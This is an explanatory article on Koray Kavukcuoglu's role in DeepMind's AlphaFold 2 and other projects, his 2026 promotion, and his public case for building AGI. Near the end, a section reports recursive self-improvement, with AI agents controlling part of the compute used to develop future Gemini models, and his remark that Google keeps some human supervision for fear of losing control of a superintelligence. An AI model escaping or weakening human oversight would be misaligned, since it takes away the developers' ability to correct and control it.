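# Koray Kavukcuoglu, AlphaFold 2 and the scientific case for AGI

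## What AlphaFold 2 does and who Koray Kavukcuoglu is

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish researcher in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. He has led Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, told staff of his promotion in messages published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. They wrote that in 13 years at DeepMind he had started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He also co-wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, with 33 others. He has publicly argued that AI speeds up science and that this is a reason to build artificial general intelligence.

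In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines a neural network with Q-learning, a method by which a program improves its choices through trial and error. The network takes the last four frames of a game, as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a number for each possible move. That number, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from making move a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Training shifts each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward r from the move plus a discount factor γ times the estimated value of the best move in the next situation s′. With the same design and settings for seven Atari games, DQN beat every earlier method on six and an expert human player on three. Each game still needed its own training run, and according to *Learning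 to Play* (2026), a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) came three years later, with Kavukcuoglu as last author. Digital audio is a string of numbers, and the paper describes a network trained to produce them one at a time, with at least 16,000 for each second of sound. The network computes probabilities for each new number from the numbers just before it, which covered about the last quarter of a second in the version that read text aloud. The program then picks a value and feeds it back in as input for the next. Listeners scored the network's American English at 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for recordings of a real speaker.

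### Specialised models, general-purpose models and AGI

DQN, WaveNet and AlphaFold 2 are specialised models, each built and trained for one kind of problem. A general-purpose model, such as DeepMind's Gemini, handles many kinds of task, including translation, programming and answering questions about images, often without extra training for each. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a drift in AI research from specialised systems towards general ones. Its example of the older style is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also classes AlphaFold as superhuman at its one task, since no scientist can predict a protein's structure from its sequence as accurately.

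*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The hard part is choosing which humans to compare it with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that passed the median on all ten would match at least half of that sample. Shah and colleagues plan for a much higher bar, the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The choice matters for an argument about science because the median adult does not do research. AlphaFold 2 would fail either test because it only predicts a protein's structure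 from its sequence.

### The structure prediction problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds; biologists call each link in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Christian Anfinsen, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1972, found that a protein that has lost its shape will fold back into the same one. The sequence of amino acids must therefore hold most of the information about the structure, and the structure prediction problem is to compute the structure from the sequence. Trying every shape is hopeless, because a chain of only 100 residues has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, according to an estimate cited in the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background to that year's prize.

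Biologists can measure a structure instead, but this is slow. In X-ray crystallography, the method behind the first protein structures, they have to produce the protein, purify it and crystallise it, then work out where the atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Many proteins crystallise badly, and biologists usually have to change the conditions and try again. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that determining a single protein's structure takes months to years. By 2024 biologists had identified more than 200 million protein sequences, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 200,000 entries, or roughly one for every thousand sequences.

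The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. The test is blind: laboratories that have just solved a structure withhold it until the teams have submitted their predictions from the sequence. A team that checked its method only against the public archive could tune it, knowingly or not, to structures it had already seen.

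CASP's main score is the percentage of residues predicted to be close to their measured positions, averaged over several distance cut-offs, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Up to 2016, the best entries averaged below 40 on the hardest targets. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised this to about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, raised it to about 90 in 2020. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry treats a score of 90 as being as accurate as experiment, because measured structures also contain errors.

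### How AlphaFold 2 works

First, standard software searches databases of more than two billion protein sequences for evolutionary relatives of the target and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. If laboratories have already measured the structure of a similar protein, AlphaFold 2 can also use that structure as a template.

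The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit unless a second mutation makes the other smaller. The corresponding columns of the alignment therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time, and in the 1990s researchers began to use such pairs to guess which residues are in contact. But if residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together without touching, and for about twenty years the standard methods could not tell direct links from indirect ones.

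AlphaFold 2's network updates two tables together. One begins as the alignment. The other has a cell for every pair of residues, holding numbers that describe how the two relate. A protein of 384 residues therefore needs 147,456 cells. Both tables pass through 48 successive stages, which Jumper and colleagues call Evoformer blocks. In each block, the network compares the columns of the alignment with one another and adds the result to the pair table. The pair table in turn affects which parts of the alignment get the most weight in the next update. Earlier designs passed information from the alignment to the pairs only once, whereas AlphaFold 2 does so in every block. A better guess about contacts can therefore change how the network weights the alignment, which can then improve the guess.

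A table of pairs can easily describe an impossible object. If residue i lies 5 Å from residue k, and k lies 5 Å from j, then i and j can be at most 10 Å apart. In general, d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j). Jumper and colleagues designed the "triangle updates" in each block around this rule. To revise the cell for i and j, the network uses the cells that link each of them to a third residue k, for every possible k. The design doesn't force the cells to obey the inequality, but it brings the relevant numbers together so that the network can learn during training to make them agree. The team built two versions of the update. Either one alone gave accurate structures, but using both worked better.

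The structure module produces the first coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms and starts with all the triangles at one point, facing the same way. In each of several rounds, it uses the pair table and the target's own row of the alignment to compute a shift and a rotation for each triangle. The module does not hold the chain together during these rounds. Neighbouring residues can drift apart and come back, so every region can adjust at the same time without moving the rest of the chain. Small additional networks compute the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

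The output then goes back into the network for another pass, which the team calls recycling. To see how the structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to produce it after each of the 48 blocks, giving 192 snapshots over four passes. A bacterial protein named LmrP had its final shape within the first few blocks. ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, kept rearranging through nearly the full depth of the network. After the last pass, conventional physics software adjusts the bonds between atoms, which removes distracting flaws but does not make the prediction more accurate.

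Along with the coordinates, the network outputs a confidence score for each residue, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the structure is there. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains from structures released after the training data cutoff, and found a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. That is high enough to help a biologist decide which predictions to rely on, but some predictions with high scores can still be wrong.

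DeepMind trained the network on structures that other researchers had measured and the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. The team then ran a first version on about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the measured structures. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. The finished network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 residues, not counting the search for related sequences.

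### Accuracy and limits

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth CASP in 2020, and Jumper and colleagues report its results on 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit). They calculated error by laying the predicted backbone over the measured one, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, and taking the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 Å, the width of two carbon atoms. When all atoms were counted, including side chains, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best method.

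Leaving out 5% of the residues makes the reported errors look somewhat smaller. Jumper and colleagues do it because crystals produce artefacts, and they acknowledge that the discarded part will sometimes contain real errors. But the same rule applies to every entrant, so it can hardly explain a threefold gap. The result doesn't depend on a lucky set of targets either. On 3,144 newer chains with no close match among the training structures, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This test was harder because it scored whole chains, so it also counted mistakes in how the domains are positioned relative to one another.

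One of the two main weaknesses the paper reports is that accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Beyond about 100, more sequences add little. The team saw the same effect when it reran the CASP proteins without two of its large sequence databases. Removing either one lowered the score by less than a point on CASP's 100-point scale. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points on average, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine the details without it. If so, this qualifies the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's suggestion that AlphaFold 2 has in effect learned the physical forces between atoms, because a program that had fully learned the physics would not need the sequences of related proteins.

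AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends on the proteins around them. Many proteins work in complexes of several chains, and some domains, such as those that bridge two other parts of a complex, get their shape almost entirely from contacts with different chains. The network receives only the one sequence, so its input lacks the partners that shape such a domain. AlphaFold 2 has less trouble with complexes of identical chains, and often predicts these well even when the copies wind around one another. Jumper and colleagues expected that a later system could use the same ideas to predict complexes of different proteins.

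## His recorded part in AlphaFold and in running DeepMind's science

Jumper and colleagues end the AlphaFold 2 paper with a statement listing, by initials, what each of the 34 authors did. Koray Kavukcuoglu, listed as K.K., appears three times. He is one of four people who "conceived the AlphaFold project", with Demis Hassabis, Richard Evans and Andrew Senior. He is also one of five who managed the research and one of seven who contributed technical advice and ideas, and he is the only person on all three lists.

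Kavukcuoglu's initials are not on either list of people who built the system. One list names the thirteen authors who developed the network's architecture and training. The other names thirteen, including two from the first, who worked on the software for handling data, analysing results and running the network. He is also not among the ten who wrote the paper or the eleven who filed patent applications. He is 32nd in the order of authors, and a note marks the first 18 authors and Hassabis, who is last, as equal contributors.

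The authors credit Jumper, Evans and Senior, not Kavukcuoglu, with conceiving the "end-to-end approach", one of the main differences from the first AlphaFold. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes that earlier system, which worked in two steps. A neural network predicted the distance between each pair of residues. A separate optimisation procedure then gradually changed the angles along the chain until the shape fitted the predicted distances as well as possible. AlphaFold 2's network produces the coordinates itself, so training can use errors in the final structure to correct every earlier stage.

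"Conceived the AlphaFold project" seems more likely to refer to DeepMind's whole effort on protein structure than to the 2021 redesign. Jumper led the research on AlphaFold 2 with Hassabis, so if the phrase meant the redesign, his co-authors would hardly have left him off the list of people who conceived it. On that reading, Kavukcuoglu helped to start the work before DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Senior and colleagues do not state who conceived the project, so the evidence for this part of his role is a single line from 2021.

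The contribution statement is better evidence than a company announcement because the authors were describing their own work, and it was published under all 34 names, including those of people with reason to object if a manager took too much credit. But the wording is vague. "Managed the research" could mean meeting the team every week or deciding how many people and chips it received. The authors do not record how much time anyone spent or whose advice changed the design. "Technical advice and ideas" could describe supplying a decisive idea or commenting on a few experiments.

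Kavukcuoglu's absence from the patent applications means little, since Hassabis is not on them either. His absence from the list of people who developed the network is more significant. That list includes Oriol Vinyals, another senior researcher who gave advice, so the authors separately credited an adviser who also worked on the design.

### The other AlphaFold papers

Kavukcuoglu had a similar part in the first AlphaFold. He is listed 18th of 19 authors on the 2020 paper. Senior led the team, and eleven people designed and built the system with advice from Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis and David Silver. Kavukcuoglu managed the project with Hassabis and two others. He also contributed to writing the paper, which he did not do for the 2021 paper.

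*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to AlphaFold 2 that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. Kavukcuoglu is not among its 48 authors, most of whom worked at DeepMind or at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis runs. Nineteen of them also co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, including Jumper, Hassabis and Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, which applies AI to problems in biology, physics, mathematics and other sciences.

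| | First AlphaFold (2020) | AlphaFold 2 (2021) | AlphaFold 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu | 18th of 19 authors; advised, managed, helped with the writing | 32nd of 34; conceived the project, managed, advised | Not an author |
| Kohli | 15th; analysed results, helped with the writing | 33rd; managed, advised | 45th of 48 |
| Hassabis | 19th; advised, managed, helped with the writing | 34th; led, conceived the project, managed, wrote | 47th |
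| Jumper | 3rd; built the system, analysed results, helped with the writing | 1st; led, built the network, conceived the end-to-end approach, wrote | 48th |

Kavukcuoglu is not an author of the 2024 AlphaFold 3 paper, but he may still have had a say in the project, since an executive can oversee work without being an author. Of the seven people who advised on AlphaFold 2, only Kohli is an author of the AlphaFold 3 paper. Kohli had no management role in the 2020 paper but shared one with Kavukcuoglu in the 2021 paper. Kohli may have taken over Kavukcuoglu's part in managing AlphaFold between 2020 and 2024, but author lists cannot establish that.

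Kavukcuoglu is also listed as an author on DeepMind's 2022 *Nature* paper about controlling the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. His name appears near the end of the list, beside those of Kohli and Hassabis. He is therefore credited on DeepMind's scientific work beyond proteins, though his place in an author list alone does not show what he did.

### The Nobel Prize

Hassabis and Jumper received the most public credit for AlphaFold. Each was awarded a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker, an American biochemist, for designing new proteins by computer. Hassabis and Jumper are likewise the only two people who "led the research" in the 2021 contribution statement.

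A Nobel Prize in Chemistry can go to at most three people, so the choice of winners is little guide to how much anyone else contributed. Evans did not share the prize either, although on the published evidence he had a stronger claim than Kavukcuoglu. Evans helped to conceive the project and the end-to-end approach, worked on the network and the software around it, and helped to write the paper.

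Google does not usually present AlphaFold as Kavukcuoglu's achievement. Pichai's message on Kavukcuoglu's promotion mentions WaveNet and DQN but not AlphaFold. *Pushmeet Kohli*, a profile on Google's website, lists AlphaFold first among Kohli's key work.

### Kavukcuoglu's posts

Kavukcuoglu was DeepMind's vice president of research and later its chief technology officer. In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis do not date either appointment or describe what the posts covered. A vice president of research would normally be responsible for many teams, which fits his place among AlphaFold's managers. But the title is too broad to show whether he oversaw the whole science programme.

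The Information's *Google DeepMind*, an organisation chart last updated in March 2025, shows Hassabis in charge of around 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. In a lab that large, a chief technology officer could easily be responsible for the Gemini models and have little to do with biology.

In June 2025 Google made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect, a new post, and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to a memo by Pichai that Reuters reported on. He would move from London to California and speed up the use of DeepMind's models in Google's products. He remained DeepMind's chief technology officer and still reported to Hassabis in that job. The duties Reuters quoted from the memo were about products.

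Over the following year he took on more of Hassabis's work. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who described him as increasingly passing responsibility for the Gemini models and Google's consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also reports that oversight of Gemini moved to California with him. Neither article describes him taking over the science teams. Constantin adds that Yann LeCun, the deep learning researcher under whom Kavukcuoglu studied at New York University, calls him a great engineer who acquired rare skills in managing research, a description close to the part he played in AlphaFold.

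On 5 August 2026, Google made Kavukcuoglu head of Google DeepMind. His title is senior vice president, and he reports to Pichai. Pichai listed Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research", and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. Kavukcuoglu also kept his post as chief AI architect.

Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Under the heading "AGI and science", Pichai wrote that Hassabis would give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that he was handing over day-to-day operations and would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. He also planned to work more on drug discovery at Isomorphic.

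### Who oversees the science programme

Kohli's group is formally called the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit. According to Google's profile of him, it works on biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. He is a vice president at DeepMind and the chief scientist of Google Cloud, which rents out computing.

The profile does not name Kohli's superior, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentions Kohli in the August messages. It is therefore unclear whether Kohli reported to Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis or someone else, either before or after the reorganisation.

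Some evidence suggests that Kavukcuoglu had some authority over this work. He managed AlphaFold through two generations, was vice president of research, and is listed as an author of the fusion paper. Since August he has led the laboratory that includes Kohli's unit, so the unit would normally report to him. "Frontier AI research" might also include the unit, although the phrase more naturally means research towards better general-purpose models.

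Pichai and Hassabis linked science to Hassabis's new role, and a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that the role was meant to focus on advancing science and long-term strategy. Perhaps Hassabis sets the scientific direction while Kavukcuoglu handles staff and budgets. That would fit both men's announced duties, but Google has not described such a division. The documents support the claim that Kavukcuoglu managed particular science projects and now heads the laboratory, but not that he ran the whole science programme for years.

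### Readings of the August 2026 reorganisation

Martin Peers of The Information argued that the announcement changed little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. In Peers's view, Hassabis was the laboratory's public face and a visionary scientist, and would remain both. If Peers is right, Kavukcuoglu may have been in charge of the science teams well before August.

The evidence for a narrower transfer is better. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", which confirms that Kavukcuoglu was already responsible for much of Gemini. But Hassabis also wrote that he was only now giving up his operational duties, so he must still have had some. Albergotti's two sources also described a handover of Gemini and consumer AI.

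Three unnamed DeepMind engineers saw a more important change, Nolan (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought DeepMind was losing some of its independence because it had lost its chief executive and Google had not appointed another. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

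A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View. The company said that it remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay there, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Some of what the three anonymous engineers described is not in doubt. The head of DeepMind now works in California, reports to Google's chief executive, and does not hold the title of chief executive. Three engineers cannot speak for thousands of employees, however, and nobody outside Google can easily check the spokesperson's promise that the laboratory will have autonomy within this arrangement.

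The reorganisation also came while Google was under commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next large model, had missed three release deadlines, which three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed on Google not giving AI coding enough priority. One said that Google usually responds to poor performance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Such a reallocation could move computing power from the science programme to Gemini, though the engineer did not say that this had happened. Pichai presented the reorganisation as a way to speed up work on Gemini and pursue AGI and science at the same time.

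### The departure of AlphaFold authors

John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him on AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, also went to Anthropic. All three are among the thirteen people who developed AlphaFold 2's architecture and training.

Vinyals, who is on the same list, left for a different company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Vinyals and Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor. Google announced Dean's departure on the same day as Hassabis's move, but a company spokesperson said the two were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

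DeepMind has therefore lost at least four of the thirteen people who developed the network, including one of the two who led the research. Those who managed the project have been more likely to stay. Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, two of the four who conceived AlphaFold, now hold DeepMind's two most senior posts, and Kohli, who managed the research with them, leads the science programme.

Jumper left more than a month before Kavukcuoglu's promotion, so he was not reacting to the announcement, but he could have been reacting to the shift that preceded it. Staff had heard rumours for months that power was moving to California. The employees who spoke to Nolan instead attributed the wave of departures to aggressive recruitment by richer rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of making a fortune from shares in laboratories that had not yet gone public. Google replied that people regularly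 move between technology companies. Nolan does not report the reasons Jumper, Adler or Pritzel themselves gave for leaving.

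## His public case that AI speeds science and that AGI is worth building

Koray Kavukcuoglu made his fullest public argument for AGI in a short essay on DeepMind's website. Kavukcuoglu (2021), in *Real-world challenges for AGI*, summarised a talk he had given that September at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. When people imagine AGI they tend to think of robots, he wrote, but solutions to society's hardest problems are much closer to the truth. He did not number his steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

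1. AI already helps scientists work out the rules behind complicated systems, including rules they might never have found unaided.
2. AI research deals mostly with prediction (forecasting how a system will evolve) and control (choosing actions that steer it), and AGI will need algorithms for both that can cope with the variety of the real world.
3. Problems such as weather and fusion call for algorithms of this kind, so working on them advances AGI research as well as helping society.
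4. As algorithms become more general, they will solve more real-world problems.

Conclusion: this work will gradually contribute to a system that "one day will help solve everything else, too".

The first premise is about the present, and Kavukcuoglu's examples are protein folding and weather forecasting. He mentions protein folding only once and doesn't mention AlphaFold or his own part in it, although the AlphaFold 2 paper had come out a few months earlier. The fourth premise is a forecast, and the conclusion depends heavily on it because the systems he describes are all specialised models.

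"More general" could also mean either one design that researchers can retrain for each task, as with DQN, or one network that handles many tasks, as with Gemini. Kavukcuoglu writes about algorithms becoming more general and then about "a system" that helps with everything else, but he does not explain how reusable methods would lead to a single system.

### Weather and fusion

His two main examples both relate to climate change. Better forecasts help people cope with its effects, and fusion could remove one of its causes by supplying clean energy.

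Kavukcuoglu uses weather as his example of prediction. He calls it almost impossible to model precisely, but thinks a network can infer causes and effects from large amounts of historical data. DeepMind worked with the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, and started from generative models, which learn to produce new images or video clips resembling those they trained on. The resulting system uses 20 minutes of weather data to produce several possible sequences of radar maps, from which it predicts heavy rain over the next 90 minutes. He expected such forecasts to help emergency services, energy managers and the people who issue flood warnings.

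Kavukcuoglu's example of control is fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. The fuel has to be a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms break up into charged particles, and magnetic fields hold it in place. Some plasma shapes are more stable or could yield more energy than others. With the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, DeepMind used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach behind DQN, to train a controller that adjusts the plasma's shape at 10,000 interactions per second. The algorithms came from robotics, and he presents them as an advance on models that experts had built by hand.

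He makes a stronger claim about fusion than about weather. The controller dealt with only one component of fusion, and he believes that fusion as a whole requires "a general algorithm that can solve many different components at once". If he is right, a collection of separate specialised models would not be enough. This is the essay's most direct link between a scientific goal and the need for generality.

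Kavukcuoglu also writes that without expert collaboration, AI researchers "cannot make significant progress in real-world domains". Specialists are needed to identify which paths in a field are worth following. This limits how much he claims for AI. Even in the closing line, he writes that the future system will "help solve" the remaining problems, which leaves room for human scientists.

### AGI for science, and science for AGI

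The essay combines the claim that AGI would help science with the claim that science is a good way to develop AGI. Either could be true without the other. A company might reach AGI by training models on text and code, without running any scientific projects, and scientists might still find it extremely useful. Weather and fusion projects might be excellent training for AI researchers even if specialised models served scientists just as well as AGI.

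Only the claim that AGI would help science is a reason to build it. The claim about how to develop AGI gives a laboratory that has already decided to build it a reason to keep a science programme.

Kavukcuoglu's examples are better evidence that AI research helps science than that scientific work helps AI research. The rain forecasts grew out of models for images and video, and the plasma controller grew out of algorithms for robots. He gives no example of a technique that DeepMind invented for a scientific problem, such as controlling plasma, and later used in a more general system.

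He names some problems that AGI research still had to solve, including causality, efficient learning and transfer (using what a system has learned on one task to do another). Both projects involved a kind of transfer, in which researchers carried the method from one field to the other. An AGI would have to do that itself.

### From scientific problems to products

Since 2025, Kavukcuoglu's interviews have centred on Gemini. On the Big Technology podcast, probably in mid-2025, he discussed whether the path to AGI depends on scale or new techniques, and how a mode called DeepThink could improve a model's reasoning. In November 2025 he talked about Gemini 3 with Logan Kilpatrick on a Google podcast, in an episode titled "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". Google's *Be in the know of what’s next* lists the areas they emphasised for Gemini: following instructions, using other software tools,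 and internationalisation. Longport's *How can Gemini turn the tide?*, a report on the same conversation, is mostly about how Google caught up with its rivals.

After the launch of Gemini 3, Kavukcuoglu was cautious about how close AGI was. He told the *Financial Times* that Google did not have a recipe for it and that it remained a research goal, according to Telecom Live's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*. OODA Loop also summarised the interview, under a headline about turning abstract AI thinking into easy-to-use products.

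He has discussed similar topics in interviews as head of DeepMind. Google described his September 2026 conversation with Kilpatrick as being about "frontier models, coding agents, and building AGI". *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) covers an interview about Gemini's move from answering questions to completing tasks for users. In The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, Jessica Lessin asked him about Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive.

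In November 2026, Kavukcuoglu spoke for 47 minutes on DeepMind's own podcast with its presenter, Hannah Fry, seven years after their last conversation. According to the episode description on moon.fm (2026), DeepMind was focused in 2019 on "specialized breakthroughs like AlphaGo and AlphaFold", while Kavukcuoglu is now leading the push towards general-purpose intelligence with Gemini. The listed topics include "why real-world products are essential to building AGI".

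In 2021 Kavukcuoglu's examples of real-world problems that would advance AGI were weather and fusion, on which the partners were meteorologists and plasma physicists. By 2026 products had taken over much of that role. This is plausible, because millions of users will give a model tasks that its developers would never think to test. But it is a different theory of how to reach AGI, and a laboratory that accepted it would have less need for scientific projects as a way to develop its models.

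The change is weaker evidence about whether he still thinks AGI would help science. He has not withdrawn that claim, and he may have talked about coding agents because interviewers asked about them. He gave the 2021 talk to an audience at a physics laboratory, which would naturally lead him to emphasize the scientific side of his case. Google also wrote its episode descriptions to attract listeners, so the episodes could have covered science without the descriptions mentioning it.

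Another possible explanation is his job. *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a Google biography from before his promotion, describes him as leading the development of generative models and "their integration into Google's products at scale". Other people have presented the science publicly. In March 2026, Pushmeet Kohli discussed AlphaGo's influence on science, including protein folding. That autumn, the DeepMind podcast featured Peter Battaglia on weather forecasting and the neuroscience researchers Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld on the brain.

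### Self-improvement and human oversight

On 29 November 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview with Kavukcuoglu by Stephen Morris. In the Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Morris (2026) quotes him as calling leadership in AI the company's top priority and reaching AGI first its fixed compass. The article covers new models, customers, computing power and departing researchers. Kavukcuoglu gives no scientific reason in it for wanting AGI.

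He told Morris that self-improvement was behind Gemini's recent progress and its faster releases. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, a Taiwanese report on the interview, 羅 (2026) describes self-improvement as a cycle in which AI helps develop new models by writing code, designing experiments or analysing test results, and the improved models then help with the next round. AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future versions of Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

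The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures on AI's role in coding from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, one of four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to give repeated guidance or contributions on about 88% of changes. The figures do not measure how much faster research went, since writing code is only one part of it.

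Self-improvement fits the 2021 argument because it is AI speeding up one science, the study of AI, though Kavukcuoglu does not spell this out in the interview. If it works well, each better model would help build the next, and AI research could supply much of the feedback that he once expected from weather and fusion. Other sciences would then matter less to the system's development and would benefit mainly once it was finished.

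It also brings a risk that was absent from the essay. In 2021 Kavukcuoglu discussed no dangers from AGI. The closest he came was to urge AI researchers to join natural and social scientists in imagining a world with AGI. In 2026 he told Morris that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, because it feared losing control of a superintelligence. 羅 reports the same position and the same reason.

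Both reports paraphrase him in translation, so the strength of the commitment is uncertain. As they word it, the commitment is fairly weak, because a company could hand over most decisions to AI and still keep some supervision. Neither report describes which decisions people must approve or what would make Google slow down. He presents oversight as a condition on how Google pursues AGI and does not suggest that the danger might be a reason to delay it.

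Kavukcuoglu has grown more confident since the Gemini 3 interview, mostly about Google's competitive position. He told Morris he was completely certain that Google would set the standard at the frontier. The definition of AGI remains unsettled, according to The News International.

As Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu helps to settle disputes over scarce computing chips. He accepted that teams will compete for computing power and budgets, but denied that one team's gain has to be another's loss, because their work builds on itself and each part helps the others. This resembles his 2021 view that useful applications and AGI research advance together. But the teams Morris names in this context work on chips, cloud computing and Google's main products, so it is not clear that Kavukcuoglu had the science programme in mind.

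### How Hassabis argues for AI in science

Demis Hassabis has made a longer and more personal case. In an interview with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he went into AI because questions about time, gravity and consciousness had haunted him since childhood, and he wants AI to help answer them. In his essay, Kavukcuoglu appeals to practical problems, above all climate change, and does not express this wish to understand reality for its own sake.

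Hassabis thinks AI works in science because most things in nature have a stable structure that has survived over time. A neural network can often learn the pattern behind that structure and use it to rule out nearly all the possibilities in advance. The board game Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. Hassabis also suspects ordinary computers may be able to model far more of physics than most physicists assume. Kavukcuoglu's remark that a network can infer cause and effect in the weather from past data is compatible with this theory, but it does not commit him to Hassabis's ideas about physics.

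Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis also classify scientific problems differently. Kavukcuoglu's two categories, prediction and control, describe what the AI has to do. Hassabis asks whether a problem is ready for AI, and looks for a huge space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to optimise. Among problems that qualify, he prefers what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. He counts protein folding among them, and says DeepMind's work on fusion and weather also meets his criteria.

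Hassabis puts curing disease first among the benefits he hopes for, followed by energy, climate and the environment. Kavukcuoglu's essay has almost nothing on health beyond protein folding and a brief mention of how viruses mutate.

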